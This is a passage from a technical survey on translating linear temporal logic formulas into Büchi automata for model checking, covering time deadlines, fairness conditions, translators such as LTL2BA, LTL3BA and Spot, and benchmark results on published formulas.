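Post and Hoenicke mention deadlines of 10 ms and 10 seconds. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) includes a 15-minute time limit for a lung ventilator.

The number of states grows linearly with the length of the LTL formula, and is only about a third of the number of symbols in it. But engineers write the time bound in digits, as in "within 1000 ms", rather than as a thousand X operators, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of digits. Adding one zero to the bound multiplies the number of states by about ten.

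A 1,002-state automaton may be manageable for a single requirement, since its product with the model is at most 501 times as large as the product with the two-state automaton for a response without a deadline. Several deadlines are harder to handle together, whether as assumptions or in a check of a whole requirement set for contradictions, because each may need its own count, and the numbers of possible counts multiply.

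Translating the requirement itself also produces a larger automaton for an exact delay than for a deadline. For "q within k steps of p", the automaton only has to track the oldest unanswered request, because the response that answers it also answers the later ones. For "q exactly k steps after p", it has to record which of the last k steps contained a p, which takes 2^k states. With 1 ms steps, that is 1,024 states for a delay of 10 ms and about 10^301 for 1 second. Ordinary model checking avoids this growth because it translates the negation of the requirement, which needs only k + 2 states for an exact delay.

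The number of deadlines partly depends on how closely an engineer looks at the system. Post and Hoenicke discuss the requirement that an assistance function must be off when the car's system is in error mode. Read literally, this is G(p → ¬q), and the automaton for its negation has two states. But if one piece of software works out the mode and another runs the assistance function, there is a short lag between them. "Off within 10 ms" is then more accurate, and it needs 12 states.

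Published requirements probably make deadlines look rarer than they are in practice. Etumi and colleagues found no deadlines in their 116 space requirements, and they often had to infer the timing because the text left it out. When they showed their new patterns to five specialists, including space agency staff, several said that real systems need time limits. For example, a robot that has lost its connection should try to reconnect for a limited time before doing something else.

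### Clocks and counters

Timed logics include the time bound in the operator. In metric temporal logic, the 1-second deadline is G(p → F[0,1000] q), where the brackets give the range of allowed delays in milliseconds. A longer deadline adds only digits, so the formula stays short, but a tool that unfolds it into plain LTL produces the 3,004 symbols again. To benefit from the short formula, the tool also needs a compact way to track time.

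A timed automaton does this with clocks, variables that increase as time passes. A transition can reset a clock to zero or compare it with a constant. For the negated deadline, three control states are enough whatever the constant is. The automaton leaves the first state when p ∧ ¬q holds and sets the clock to zero. It stays in the second while q is false and moves to the third, which marks the violation, if q is still false when the clock has passed 1,000.

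Post and Hoenicke's tool for the Bosch requirements translates each requirement into Duration Calculus, a logic about periods of time. The requirement that S must follow P within c time units becomes the statement that no execution contains a period in which P holds without S, followed directly by more than c time units without S. This statement has the same form whether c is 10 ms or 10 seconds. The tool then converts the formulas into automata with clocks and analyses them with the model checker UPPAAL. UPPAAL treats whole ranges of clock values together, so it does not need a separate state for every millisecond.

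Another option is to add an integer counter to the model. The tool sets it to zero when a request arrives and increases it at each step until the response. Ten bits can hold the count for a 1-second deadline in steps of 1 ms. A checker that lists states one at a time may still visit a thousand values of the counter, while one that reasons about formulas and arithmetic does not have to list them. The tools of Mavridou and colleagues attach the intervals to operators and pass the result to checkers of the second kind, which are based on arithmetic solvers.

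These methods also have drawbacks. Checking a set of requirements for contradictions is a satisfiability problem, which is decidable for LTL but, as Post and colleagues point out, undecidable for TCTL, the timed branching-time logic that can express all of their patterns. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by using LTL with longer time steps. If every deadline in a specification is a multiple of 10 ms and nothing relevant happens in between, steps of 10 ms reduce the 1-second deadline to 100 steps and its automaton to 102 states.

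### Averages and maximums at a bank

Credit Suisse's requirements look much less like those in research papers. *Specification patterns from research to industry* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) compares specifications from research papers with those the bank wrote for its internal software services. *Open-world Software* (Bianculli, 2012) gives the full data. The research sample has 290 specifications from papers published between 2002 and 2010. For the industrial sample, the researchers drew 100 service interfaces at random from the bank's central register and extracted 625 specifications from their documentation.

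They could classify 272 of the research specifications and 562 of the industrial ones, about nine in ten of each. To do so, they had to add a group of patterns for services to the existing catalogues. A specification can match more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Research (272) | Credit Suisse (562) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events per interval | 2 | 201 |
| Maximum number of events per interval | 0 | 168 |
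| Condition on the data in messages | 47 | 97 |
| Average response time | 5 | 91 |
| Response, no deadline | 76 | 11 |
| Response within a deadline | 52 | 0 |
| Precedence | 22 | 0 |
| Absence | 20 | 1 |

Patterns from the 1999 catalogue have only 12 matches among the bank's specifications. Most of the specifications limit an average or a maximum over a period of time, such as the number of requests per hour during business hours. The document format may partly explain this, because each interface description has a section for such assertions. Even so, a company can write hundreds of specifications in which the typical formula from the literature hardly appears.

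After this study, Bianculli designed a specification language that includes averages and maximums and showed how to translate it into linear temporal logic with past operators. One example property requires that when a process ends, it has called a certain service fewer than 4 times per hour on average over the last 12 hours. If each step is one minute, this means fewer than 48 calls in 720 steps. The translation describes the opposite case, 48 calls or more, by listing every way of choosing 48 of the 720 steps. There are about 2 × 10^75 ways, so the formula is too long to write down.

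This growth comes from the translation, which Bianculli says was meant to be easy to understand rather than efficient, leaving efficient verification to later work. To find a violation, an automaton can guess where a bad 12-hour period begins and then track the minutes elapsed and the calls so far. With at most 720 values for the minutes and 49 for the calls, it needs about 35,000 states. That is still a lot for a one-sentence requirement, and almost all of them come from counting to 720 and 48.

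The LTL formula for a condition on data grows with the number of possible values. One such condition is that an ID used in one message must never appear in a later one. LTL has no variables for IDs, so the translation needs a separate copy of the condition for each possible ID. With a thousand IDs, the formula is a thousand times as long, but a checker can check the copies one at a time, and each has a small automaton.

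### Many requirements, each of them short

Post and Hoenicke report that a single automotive product often has thousands of requirements, and that some specification documents at Bosch ran to more than 100 pages. The 16 components in their study each had between 9 and 81 requirements. The 11 Spectra applications each had between 1 and 159 requirements in English.

Making such a specification precise often adds requirements instead of lengthening existing ones. Farrell and colleagues describe an aircraft engine controller for which an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English. After discussions with the partner and a study of 20 test cases, the researchers had 42 requirements in FRET, made up of the original 14 and 28 that spelled them out in more detail.

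## Formulas with fairness conditions and the translator LTL2BA

Most of the properties in the industrial collections are short, but a checker may have to translate much more than the property. If a property holds only under fairness assumptions, all of them go into the same formula. In 2001, Gastin and Oddoux measured how long the translators of the time took for such formulas, using a response property with n fairness conditions:

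θₙ = ¬((GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ) → G(q → F r))

Moving the negation inward gives GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ ∧ F(q ∧ G ¬r). In words, every pᵢ holds infinitely often, but some request never gets a response. The formula has 4n + 6 symbols, so θ₁₀ has 46.

Gastin and Oddoux write that formulas of this type are very common in model checking, that n is "very often greater than 5", and that the conditions are usually more complex than GF p. They give no count to support this, but it is plausible for systems with several processes. A common assumption is that a process that stays ready forever will run infinitely often. In LTL this is FG ready → GF runs, which is equivalent to GF(ready → runs). Assuming this for every process gives one condition per process.

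As with Peterson's algorithm, the checker has to assume all of these conditions at once. Suppose process 1 passes each request to process 2, which answers it. If the checker assumes only that one of them keeps running, it reports a false alarm in which the other never runs. An engineer can still start with a few assumptions, because a check that succeeds with them also succeeds with more.

### From the formula to an alternating automaton

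Gastin and Oddoux's translator, LTL2BA, works in three steps, which θ₁ is small enough to illustrate.

The first step builds an alternating automaton, in which a transition leads to a set of states rather than to a single state as in a Büchi automaton. The automaton must accept the rest of the input from every state in the set, so a run branches, with one branch for each obligation. If the set is empty, nothing remains to be checked on that branch.

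LTL2BA creates one state for each temporal subformula. For θ₁, four of them are reachable:

| State | Input | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| GF p | p | GF p |
| GF p | any | GF p and F p |
| F p | p | none |
| F p | any | F p |
| F(q ∧ G ¬r) | q ∧ ¬r | G ¬r |
| F(q ∧ G ¬r) | any | F(q ∧ G ¬r) |
| G ¬r | ¬r | G ¬r |

The run starts in both GF p and F(q ∧ G ¬r). Suppose nothing holds at the first input, q and r hold at the second, p and q hold at the third, and only p holds after that. In the first step, GF p starts a second branch, F p, which ends at the third input, where p holds. F(q ∧ G ¬r) cannot move to G ¬r at the second input, because r holds there along with q. It can move to G ¬r at the third input and stay there forever.

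The automaton must also reject runs that postpone an "eventually" forever. LTL2BA marks the states F p and F(q ∧ G ¬r), and a run is accepting if no branch visits marked states infinitely often. This is called a co-Büchi condition because it is the opposite of a Büchi condition.

Every transition in the table leads back to the same state or to one of its subformulas. An automaton whose states can be ordered like this is called very weak. A branch can never return to a state it has left, so every infinite branch eventually stays in one state. A run therefore fails the co-Büchi condition only if one of its branches stays in a marked state forever.

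Each additional fairness condition adds two reachable states, GF pᵢ and F pᵢ, so the alternating automaton for θₙ has 2n + 2 states, which is still linear in n. Blahoudek, Major and Strejček (2020) describe building such an automaton as the first step of many LTL translations.

### Merging states during construction

A model checker needs an automaton that is in one state at a time. The usual conversion from an alternating automaton with k states produces up to 2^k × 2^k states. Gastin and Oddoux avoid the second factor by first building a generalized Büchi automaton. Such an automaton has several acceptance sets, and an accepting run must visit each of them infinitely often. In LTL2BA, these sets contain transitions rather than states.

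Each state of the generalized automaton is a set of alternating-automaton states that the branches of a run occupy at the same time. There are at most 2^k such sets. Each "eventually" or "until" has its own acceptance set, containing the transitions that do not postpone it. This works because the alternating automaton is very weak, so a run fails only if it postpones a particular obligation at every step from some point on.

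For θ₁, four sets are reachable:

- GF p, F(q ∧ G ¬r)
- GF p, F p, F(q ∧ G ¬r)
- GF p, G ¬r
- GF p, F p, G ¬r

Whether F p is outstanding makes no difference, because GF p requires another p anyway. The first two sets have the same outgoing transitions, belonging to the same acceptance sets, and so do the last two. LTL2BA merges each pair, which leaves state A, where the unanswered request has yet to come, and state B, where it has come and r must stay false.

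Before merging, the automaton for θₙ has 2^(n+1) states, because each of the n obligations F pᵢ may or may not be outstanding, and the request either has yet to occur or has occurred and must go unanswered. Merging reduces the automaton to two states for every n.

LTL2BA simplifies automata by removing unreachable states, dropping any transition that another one makes redundant, and merging equivalent states. Earlier translators simplified the finished automaton, but LTL2BA compares each new transition and state with the existing ones as soon as it creates them, so it never has to store the 2^(n+1) states.

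### Adding a counter

The last step, degeneralization, turns the generalized automaton into an ordinary Büchi automaton, which has only one acceptance set. It adds a counter that tracks which acceptance set the run has to visit next. With m sets, the counter goes from 0 to m. At value j, it advances when the run takes a transition from set j + 1, and it skips ahead if that transition also belongs to the sets that follow. The states with value m are accepting, and from there the count starts again. This multiplies the number of states by at most m + 1.

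For θ₁ there are two acceptance sets, one for F(q ∧ G ¬r) and one for F p, so the bound is six states, but only three are needed. In A, F(q ∧ G ¬r) is still unfulfilled, so the counter stays at 0. In B, the counter alternates between 1, when p has yet to occur, and 2, when p has just occurred.

With the sets in this order, θₙ needs one copy of A and n + 1 copies of B, or n + 2 states in total. For θ₁₀, that is 12 states and 88 transitions.

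### The measurements of 2001

Gastin and Oddoux ran LTL2BA and Spin on a computer with 1 GB of memory. They also tested a version of LTL2BA that simplified each automaton only after it was complete.

| Fairness conditions | Spin | LTL2BA, simplifying afterwards | LTL2BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 s, 460 kB | 0.01 s, 9 kB | 0.01 s, 9 kB |
| 2 | 4.6 s, 4.2 MB | 0.01 s, 19 kB | 0.01 s, 11 kB |
| 3 | 170 s, 52 MB | 0.01 s, 86 kB | 0.01 s, 19 kB |
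| 4 | 9,600 s, 970 MB | 0.07 s, 336 kB | 0.06 s, 38 kB |
| 6 | no result | 12 s, 8.3 MB | 4.0 s, 88 kB |
| 8 | no result | 4,200 s, 260 MB | 360 s, 250 kB |
| 9 | no result | 97,000 s, 1.6 GB | 3,000 s, 490 kB |
| 10 | no result | no result | 36,000 s, 970 kB |

Wherever Spin and LTL2BA both finished, they produced identical automata. Spin therefore took 2 hours and 40 minutes and used nearly all of the computer's memory to build an automaton with six states. The blowup occurred during construction, since the property did not require a large automaton.

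Two other translators, Wring and EQLTL, did better than Spin. Wring took 8,400 seconds for a formula with six fairness conditions and crashed with seven, while EQLTL gave no answer for six within 24 hours. Gastin and Oddoux warn against comparing these times literally, because Wring is written in Perl and they could reach EQLTL only through a web server.

LTL2BA's running time is still exponential in the number of fairness conditions. Beyond five conditions, each additional one multiplies the time by about ten, and ten conditions take ten hours. Merging reduces the number of states to two, but not the number of transitions. At each step, a run can meet a fairness condition or postpone it, so the generalized automaton for θₙ has 3 · 2^n transitions, or 3,072 for n = 10. LTL2BA has to generate these transitions and compare them with one another. Most disappear when it adds the counter, because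 the automaton waits for only one condition at each counter value.

### Nested untils

Gastin and Oddoux found the same pattern in a family without fairness conditions, ¬(p₁ U (p₂ U (… U pₙ))). The formula inside the negation describes a sequence of phases, first p₁, then p₂ and so on, until pₙ holds. Spin took 43 seconds for n = 5, and 1,200 seconds and 920 MB for n = 6. LTL2BA took 0.15 seconds for n = 6, 9.2 seconds for n = 7 and 1,200 seconds for n = 8. EQLTL was slower on the smaller formulas but took 92 seconds for n = 8.

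The formula for n = 8 has 16 symbols, and an automaton with eight states recognises it. The automaton only has to record the earliest phase that the execution could still be in, since every later phase can be reached from there. One further state covers executions that no longer fit the sequence. As with the elevator formula, deep nesting makes the translation hard without making the automaton large.

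The results were similar for 200 random formulas of size 10. Spin's automata averaged 5.7 states and LTL2BA's averaged 4.5. Spin's slowest translation took 75 minutes, while LTL2BA's slowest took 0.04 seconds.

### Families with known minimal automata

We can tell how much of an automaton's size is due to the translator only if we know the smallest possible size. Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński calculated this minimum for several families of formulas in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* (2009). They had used most of these families to verify distributed protocols.

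Cichoń and colleagues prove that GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ needs exactly n + 1 states. A counter like LTL2BA's shows that n + 1 are enough. An automaton with only n states would still have to accept every execution in which the n events occur one at a time, in a fixed order that repeats forever, and there are n! such orders. They show that at most n − 1 of its states could be accepting and that, for n > 3, each of these could cover only the orders in which three particular events follow one another. For ten events, nine accepting states could cover at most 453,600 of the 3,628,800 orders.

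They then ran LTL2BA and an early version of Spot, a library of translation and model-checking programs, on five families for n from 1 to 20:

| Formula | Fewest states | LTL2BA | Spot 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ | n + 1 | minimal; 3.2 hours for n = 11, no result beyond | minimal; 20 minutes for n = 18, no result beyond |
| FG p₁ ∨ … ∨ FG pₙ | n + 1 | minimal; under 0.1 s | minimal; under 0.1 s |
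| Two sequences of n events each | (n + 1)² | too large: 25 states instead of 16 for n = 3 | too large: 31 states instead of 16 for n = 3 |
| p and q each n times in a row, with nested X | (n + 1)² | minimal; 0.13 s for n = 20, but crashed for n = 11 and 13 | minimal; 5.4 s for n = 20 |
| The same without nesting | (n + 1)² | minimal; 15 hours for n = 19, no result for n = 20 | minimal; 5.4 s for n = 20 |

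The formulas in the last two rows express the same property. For n = 19, LTL2BA took 0.11 seconds to translate the nested version and 53,450 seconds to translate the unnested one, so translation time can depend more on how an engineer writes a formula than on what it means. Spot rewrote the unnested formula into the nested one before translating it.

Both translators have since closed these gaps. Duret-Lutz reports that by 2014, Spot 1.0 and LTL3BA, the successor of LTL2BA, translated all 100 formulas into minimal automata. Spot took 150 seconds and LTL3BA took 77. Each spent more than half its time on one formula, the conjunction of 20 fairness conditions, which took Spot 90 seconds and LTL3BA 42. Its automaton has 21 states. The generalized automaton has only one state, but that state has about a million loops, one for each combination of conditions that can hold at the same time. Spot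 spent 40% of its 90 seconds adding the counter.

### Postponing the fairness conditions

LTL3BA owes part of its speed to a property of fairness conditions exploited in *LTL to Büchi Automata Translation* (Babiak, Křetínský and colleagues, 2012). Adding or removing finitely many states at the start of an execution does not change whether p holds infinitely often (GF p). The same is true of FG p and, roughly speaking, of any formula that has both an F and a G on every branch of its syntax tree. Such a formula ξ is equivalent to X ξ, so a translator can always put off checking it until the next step, a technique called suspension.

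For GF a ∧ F b, LTL2BA combines the two options for GF a with the two for F b and gets four transitions from the initial state. LTL3BA passes GF a on unchanged as long as b has not occurred, which leaves only the two options for F b. Because GF a must not be postponed forever, LTL3BA postpones it only in states that cannot lie on an accepting cycle. LTL3BA also detects states that consist only of fairness conditions, with or without a condition that must always hold, and constructs their best transitions directly.

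With a limit of one hour per formula, LTL3BA and Spot 0.7.1 (with its default settings) both translated formulas up to θ₂₀, which has 86 symbols. Faster computers account for some of the improvement over LTL2BA, which took ten hours for θ₁₀. But if LTL2BA's running time grew tenfold with each added condition, it would have needed ten billion times as long for θ₂₀ as for θ₁₀.

*Compositional Approach to Suspension and Other Improvements to LTL Translation* (Babiak, Badie and colleagues, 2013) made suspension independent of any particular translator. The method replaces the fairness part of a formula with a placeholder, translates the two parts separately and combines the automata. It checks fairness only in accepting components, which are groups of states where a run can stay forever and be accepted. In θₙ, only B forms such a component, so only B needs the counter, and n + 2 states are enough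 instead of 2(n + 1).

The test of suspension used 100 random formulas of 15 to 20 symbols, each joined to three conditions of the form GF p. Other improvements tested with it reduced the total number of states in the Büchi automata from 2,030 to 1,530, or about 15 per formula. Suspension did not contribute to this reduction, since three such conditions fit into a generalized automaton with a single state, but it made more of the automata deterministic.

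The results were different for strong fairness, GF a → GF b, which means that a process that is ready infinitely often also runs infinitely often. The generalized automaton for two such conditions already has five states. Each condition can be true in two ways: either a eventually stops occurring or b occurs infinitely often. A construction with an initial state and one state for each combination of these choices gives five states for two conditions and 2^n + 1 for n conditions. On 100 random formulas with two strong conditions each, the improvements reduced the total from 8,207 states to 3,091. Suspension accounted for only 168 of the saved states, but it cut the translation time from 181 seconds to 54.

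### Spot today

Duret-Lutz (2026), in *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot*, describes Spot as mature and routinely used in research and verification. Its formula generator, *GENLTL*, includes conjunctions of fairness conditions and the families of Cichoń and colleagues, so developers can easily test new versions on these formulas.

Slow translations of simple formulas have nevertheless turned up since. According to Spot's change log (2021), translating FG p₁ ∧ … ∧ FG p₃₂ "used to take ages" before version 2.10 and is now instantaneous. This formula is equivalent to FG(p₁ ∧ … ∧ p₃₂), whose Büchi automaton needs two states.

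Spot 2.16, released in September 2026, can build the generalized automaton state by state during a search, according to Spot's 2026 release notes. Spot uses this for satisfiability checking, where the search can stop at the first accepting cycle without building the rest of the automaton. The 90 seconds that Spot 1.0 took for 20 fairness conditions is probably out of date, but it is not clear by how much, because the release notes give no times for fairness conditions.

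### Checking without the counter

Gastin and Oddoux added the counter only because existing model checkers required it. They thought searching the generalized automaton directly would be best. Duret-Lutz (2025) recounts in *Growing an ω-Automaton Library* that Spot was designed to do this from the start.

Such a checker forms the product of the model and the generalized automaton as usual. It then looks for a strongly connected component (a set of states that can all reach one another) with at least one transition from every acceptance set, rather than for a cycle through an accepting state. If there is one, some cycle in it passes through all of these transitions and is a counterexample. The checker finds the components in one pass over the product.

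In an example from Spot's manual, the generalized automaton for GF a ∧ GF b has one state and the Büchi automaton has three. For θ₁₀, the generalized automaton has 2 states and the Büchi automaton has 12, so the product with a model of a million states has at most 2 million states instead of 12 million. Duret-Lutz reports that searching the generalized automaton is usually better when a formula has many acceptance sets, although most other model checkers still require Büchi automata.

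A checker can also keep the fairness conditions out of the formula. It translates only F(q ∧ G ¬r), whose automaton has two states, and looks for an accepting component of the product that contains, for each i, a state where pᵢ holds. The translator then never has to handle the 2^n combinations of conditions. Spin has a similar built-in option for fairness between the processes of a model, though its search uses a counter.

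Strong fairness takes a little more work to check. If a component contains a state with a but none with b, an execution that stays there can satisfy GF a → GF b only by avoiding a from some point on. The checker therefore deletes the states with a and searches the rest of the component again. Each repetition removes states, so the search takes polynomial time. The checker also does not need a separate automaton state for each combination of choices.

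## 184 published formulas run through nine translators

Most published specifications are much simpler than formulas such as θ₂₀, which are near the limit of what translators can handle. To compare translators on more ordinary formulas, Duret-Lutz collected 92 from the literature and translated them and their negations. The best translator, Spot 1.0, produced automata with 3.7 states on average.

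The 92 formulas consist of 55 from the pattern catalogue Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998, 25 from a paper by Somenzi and Bloem, and 12 from a paper by Etessami and Holzmann. Both papers appeared in 2000 and are about producing smaller Büchi automata. The formulas vary widely in length. G P has two symbols, while the catalogue's "at most twice between Q and R" has about 40. Somenzi and Bloem's list begins with p U q and p U (q U r). *Result tables from the LTL-NBW-Minimizer* (2010) gives automata with two and three states for these formulas, respectively, and the same numbers for their negations.

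### The results

Each translator had ten minutes per formula on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Six programs produced ordinary Büchi automata. LTL3BA and Spot ran with several settings, which makes nine translators in all:

| Translator | Formulas translated | Total states | States per formula | Non-deterministic automata | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin 6.2.2 | 173 | 2,166 | 12.5 | 169 | 964 s |
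| MoDeLLa | 183 | 1,312 | 7.2 | 119 | 31 s |
| LTL2BA | 184 | 1,017 | 5.5 | 173 | 0.7 s |
| ltl2nba | 184 | 952 | 5.2 | 174 | 19 s |
| LTL3BA, more deterministic | 184 | 875 | 4.8 | 124 | 1.1 s |
| LTL3BA, more deterministic, with simulation | 184 | 848 | 4.6 | 124 | 1.1 s |
| LTL3BA, with simulation | 184 | 812 | 4.4 | 172 | 1.0 s |
| Spot 1.0, "deterministic" | 184 | 683 | 3.7 | 45 | 4.3 s |
| Spot 1.0, "small" | 184 | 678 | 3.7 | 50 | 4.5 s |

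Spin ran out of memory on 11 formulas, which probably include some of the "at most twice" formulas that Debian's pattern file disables. Spin's average leaves out all 11, so it makes Spin look better than it was.

LTL2BA had fallen behind by this time. Babiak and colleagues note that it had received only one minor update since 2001. Spot was slower than LTL2BA and LTL3BA, but it translated the 184 formulas in 4.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds each.

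Blahoudek, Duret-Lutz and colleagues repeated the translation in *Is There a Best Büchi Automaton for Explicit Model Checking?* (2014), using newer versions of the translators and 178 formulas from the same three sources. LTL2BA's automata had 1,003 states in total and Spot's had 657, so the average number of states per formula hardly changed.

Spot's 184 automata have only 678 states in total, so few of them can be very large. Even if all the others had a single state, at most 26 could have 20 states or more. Maoz and Ringert's calculations lower that limit further, because they found automata with at most eight states for 93 of the 110 catalogue formulas and negations. Another translator produced an automaton with fewer states than Spot's for only one formula, and the difference was one state.

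To check the translations, the program that ran the test also formed the product of the automata for each formula and its negation. No execution can satisfy both, so this product must accept nothing. The check exposed an error in MoDeLLa, which, according to Spot's page about the benchmark, mistranslated (GF p₀ ∧ FG ¬p₁) ∨ (FG ¬p₀ ∧ GF p₁). Its automaton accepted every execution in which p₀ never holds, even if p₁ never holds either. Duret-Lutz left this automaton out of the totals.

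### What makes the automata smaller

Duret-Lutz also tested LBT, a 1999 program that produces generalized Büchi automata. LBT uses the same basic construction as Spin, but it makes only trivial changes to the formula and does not simplify the automaton afterwards. Its automata had 8,415 states in total, or 46 per formula. Spot's generalized automata for the same formulas had 636, or 3.5 per formula, so more than nine tenths of LBT's states were unnecessary.

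Spot begins by rewriting the formula. FF a means the same as F a, but translating FF a directly produces an automaton with three states, compared with two for F a. Some rewriting rules depend on one part of a formula implying another. For example, if f implies g, Spot replaces f U g with g.

A logically correct rewriting rule can still make translation harder. Somenzi and Bloem proposed rewriting F(φ ∧ GF ψ) as F φ ∧ GF ψ. For F(φ ∧ GF ψ), the translator needs an initial state where the automaton waits until φ begins and can ignore ψ. For F φ ∧ GF ψ, the translator has to account at every step for whether the input begins φ, ψ, both or neither. Spot no longer applies this rule. LTL3BA avoids the problem by suspending GF ψ, as described in the previous section.

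During translation, Spot stores each state's outgoing transitions in a standard form that makes equivalent Boolean formulas identical. It can then immediately detect when two states have the same transitions and keep only one. Like LTL2BA, it therefore merges the state for GF a with the one for F a ∧ GF a.

Spot then simplifies the finished automaton. It removes states that cannot reach an accepting cycle, since no accepting run passes through them. It also uses a technique called simulation to find states it can merge because one can match every step of the other. In LTL3BA's "more deterministic" setting, simulation reduced the total by 3%, from 875 states to 848.

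Like LTL2BA, Spot saves states by letting the counter skip ahead when it turns a generalized automaton into an ordinary one. When Blahoudek and colleagues switched off skipping in Spot, the total for their 178 formulas rose 19%, from 657 states to 785. With skipping on, the counter added only 42 states to the 636 of the generalized automata in Duret-Lutz's test. Those 184 generalized automata had only 198 acceptance sets in total, whereas θ₁₀ alone has 11.

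### Four ways to write "weak until"

The catalogue uses the weak until, a W b (a until b, or a forever), for precedence and other patterns. Many translators do not accept W, so users have to express it with other operators, such as R ("release"). The formula b R c means c holds up to and including the first state where b holds, or forever if b never holds.

Duret-Lutz compares four equivalent formulas. The state counts are for the basic translation, before any simplification of the automaton.

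| Formula | Symbols | States |
|---|---|---|
| (a U b) ∨ G a | 6 | 4 |
| a U (b ∨ G a) | 6 | 3 |
| b R (a ∨ b) | 5 | 2 |
| a W b | 3 | 2 |

The automaton for (a U b) ∨ G a has to guess at the first input whether b will ever occur. If it guesses yes, it moves to the state a U b and waits for b, which must eventually occur. If it guesses no, it moves to G a, where a must hold from then on. The initial state and a final state that accepts anything bring the total to four.

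With a U (b ∨ G a), the automaton can stay in its initial state while a holds and postpone the guess between b and G a. It no longer needs a separate state for a U b, so three states are enough.

The other two formulas require no guess. The automaton stays in its initial state as long as a holds and b does not. When b occurs, it moves to the state that accepts anything. The initial state is accepting, so a run may stay there forever.

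Some of the translators cannot read W, so the benchmark writes a W b as a U (b ∨ G a) in the catalogue formulas. Spin 6.2.2 replaces it with (a U b) ∨ G a. Spot recognises both forms and changes them back into a W b before translating, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

### How typical the formulas are

The benchmark contains each catalogue formula once, however often people use it. Only 11 of the 55 (20%) have the global scope, compared with 79% of the specifications in the 1999 survey. Chains make up 25 of the 55, but only nine of the 555 surveyed specifications. The benchmark therefore gives complicated properties far more weight than they have in practice.

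To correct for this, the automata can be weighted by how often each kind of property occurs in the survey. The eight most frequent kinds cover 468 specifications, and the automata for their negations have a weighted average of 2.1 states, or 2.2 if all the variants of the response property need a third state. The benchmark's 3.7 is thus probably too high for properties like those in the survey.

For industrial requirements, size estimates based on the catalogue can instead be too low, because none of its formulas has a deadline. The automaton for a 1-second deadline has 1,002 states, more than Spot's automata for all 184 formulas combined.

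Translator developers have also known these formulas for years. Duret-Lutz maintains Spot, and a README in Spot's source code still lists the 92 formulas as a standard benchmark. Spot's advantage may be smaller on formulas its developers have never seen.

Random formulas avoid this problem. The same README describes two random test sets, one of 100 formulas of size 10 and one of 100 formulas of size 12 to 15, plus their negations. For the 200 random formulas of Gastin and Oddoux, also of size 10, LTL2BA produced automata with at most 39 states and an average of 4.5, compared with 5.5 for the published formulas. The crude bound of 2^n for size 10 is 1,024 states.

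Even random formulas of this length produce automata far below the bound, so a formula doesn't need a human author for its automaton to be small. But random formulas cannot replace real ones in a test. A random generator does nothing to avoid redundant or contradictory parts, which engineers rarely write on purpose. A translator that is good at removing such parts will do well on random formulas but may not help with real specifications.

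A broader collection of published formulas would be better. *LTL Store* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Sickert, 2018) describes a machine-readable repository of formulas from the literature and from case studies, which also tracks which papers use which formulas. The short description doesn't give the sizes of the formulas or their automata, but researchers could use the repository to measure how large real specifications are.

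The LTL Store was loosely inspired by the Büchi Store, a database of automata. Some researchers have suggested that such a database could replace much of the work on translators, since users could look up the best automaton for a common formula. Duret-Lutz finds the idea useful but objects that "best" depends on what the automaton is for. For example, a program that monitors a running system needs a deterministic automaton, while a model checker may work better with a smaller, nondeterministic one.

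### The case for more deterministic automata

A smaller automaton can lead to a larger product, even though translator developers try to save states to keep the product small. Saving states only lowers the upper limit on the product's size. Blahoudek and colleagues give an example for GF a, in which the model is a loop of three states and a is true in all of them. An automaton that cycles through three states stays in step with the model, so the product has three states. A two-state automaton gets out of step, and the product has six.

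Sebastiani and Tonetta (2003), in *“More Deterministic” vs. “Smaller” Büchi Automata for Efficient LTL Model Checking*, argue that a translator should try to reduce the automaton's choices instead of its states. When an automaton state allows several moves for the same input, each step of the model can lead to several product states. Limiting the automaton state to one move per input ensures that a product state has no more successors than the corresponding model state.

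Their example is the formula (p ∨ X φ₁) ∧ (q ∨ X φ₂). If p is false now, φ₁ has to hold from the next state on, and if q is false now, φ₂ does. Multiplying out the brackets gives four options:

| Must hold now | Must hold from the next state on |
|---|---|
| p and q | nothing |
| p | φ₂ |
| q | φ₁ |
| nothing | φ₁ and φ₂ |

Suppose the model can move to four states, one for each combination of p and q. The state where both hold fits all four options, the two states where only one holds fit two each, and the state where neither holds fits one. The product therefore has nine successors.

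MoDeLLa, Sebastiani and Tonetta's translator, instead splits cases by whether p and q are true. The second option requires p and ¬q, the third ¬p and q, and the last ¬p and ¬q. Each model state fits exactly one option, so the product has only four successors.

Making an automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially. Sebastiani and Tonetta argue that the additional states do not have to enlarge the product, because each state of the larger automaton also fits fewer model states. In the example, every deterministic option fits a quarter of all inputs, while the original options fit a quarter, a half, a half and all of them.

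This reply does not always hold. For G p₁ ∨ … ∨ G pₙ, a non-deterministic automaton needs n + 1 states and the smallest deterministic one needs 2^n − 1. With ten propositions, that is 11 states versus 1,023. Duret-Lutz reports that the smaller automaton worked better in experiments on real model-checking problems where the checker had to build the whole product. Spot's "small" setting therefore keeps a deterministic automaton only if it has no more states than the alternative.

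Sebastiani and Tonetta tested their idea on random systems with 5,000 states, averaging between 2 and 64 successors per state. They used 400 random formulas of size 15 as well as the formulas of Somenzi and Bloem and of Etessami and Holzmann, and they translated the negations too. Without any rewriting or later simplification, MoDeLLa's products had fewer states and transitions than those of the three other translators tested. MoDeLLa's lead shrank once all the translators used these steps.

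Duret-Lutz's benchmark confirms part of this result. He combined each automaton with a random 200-state system to form a product. MoDeLLa's automata had about 300 more states in total than LTL2BA's, but their products had 24% fewer transitions. LTL3BA's "more deterministic" setting had a similar effect. With simulation switched on in both cases, it added 36 states to the automata and removed 32% of the transitions from the products.

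The number of states in a product roughly determines how much memory a search needs, and the number of transitions determines how long it takes. MoDeLLa therefore saved time but used more memory. Spot avoids this trade-off on most of these formulas because its automata are both smaller and more deterministic than those of the other translators. In a separate experiment, Duret-Lutz switched on only Spot's technique for making automata more deterministic. This removed 40% of the transitions from the products for the 92 formulas, but only 0.33% of the states.

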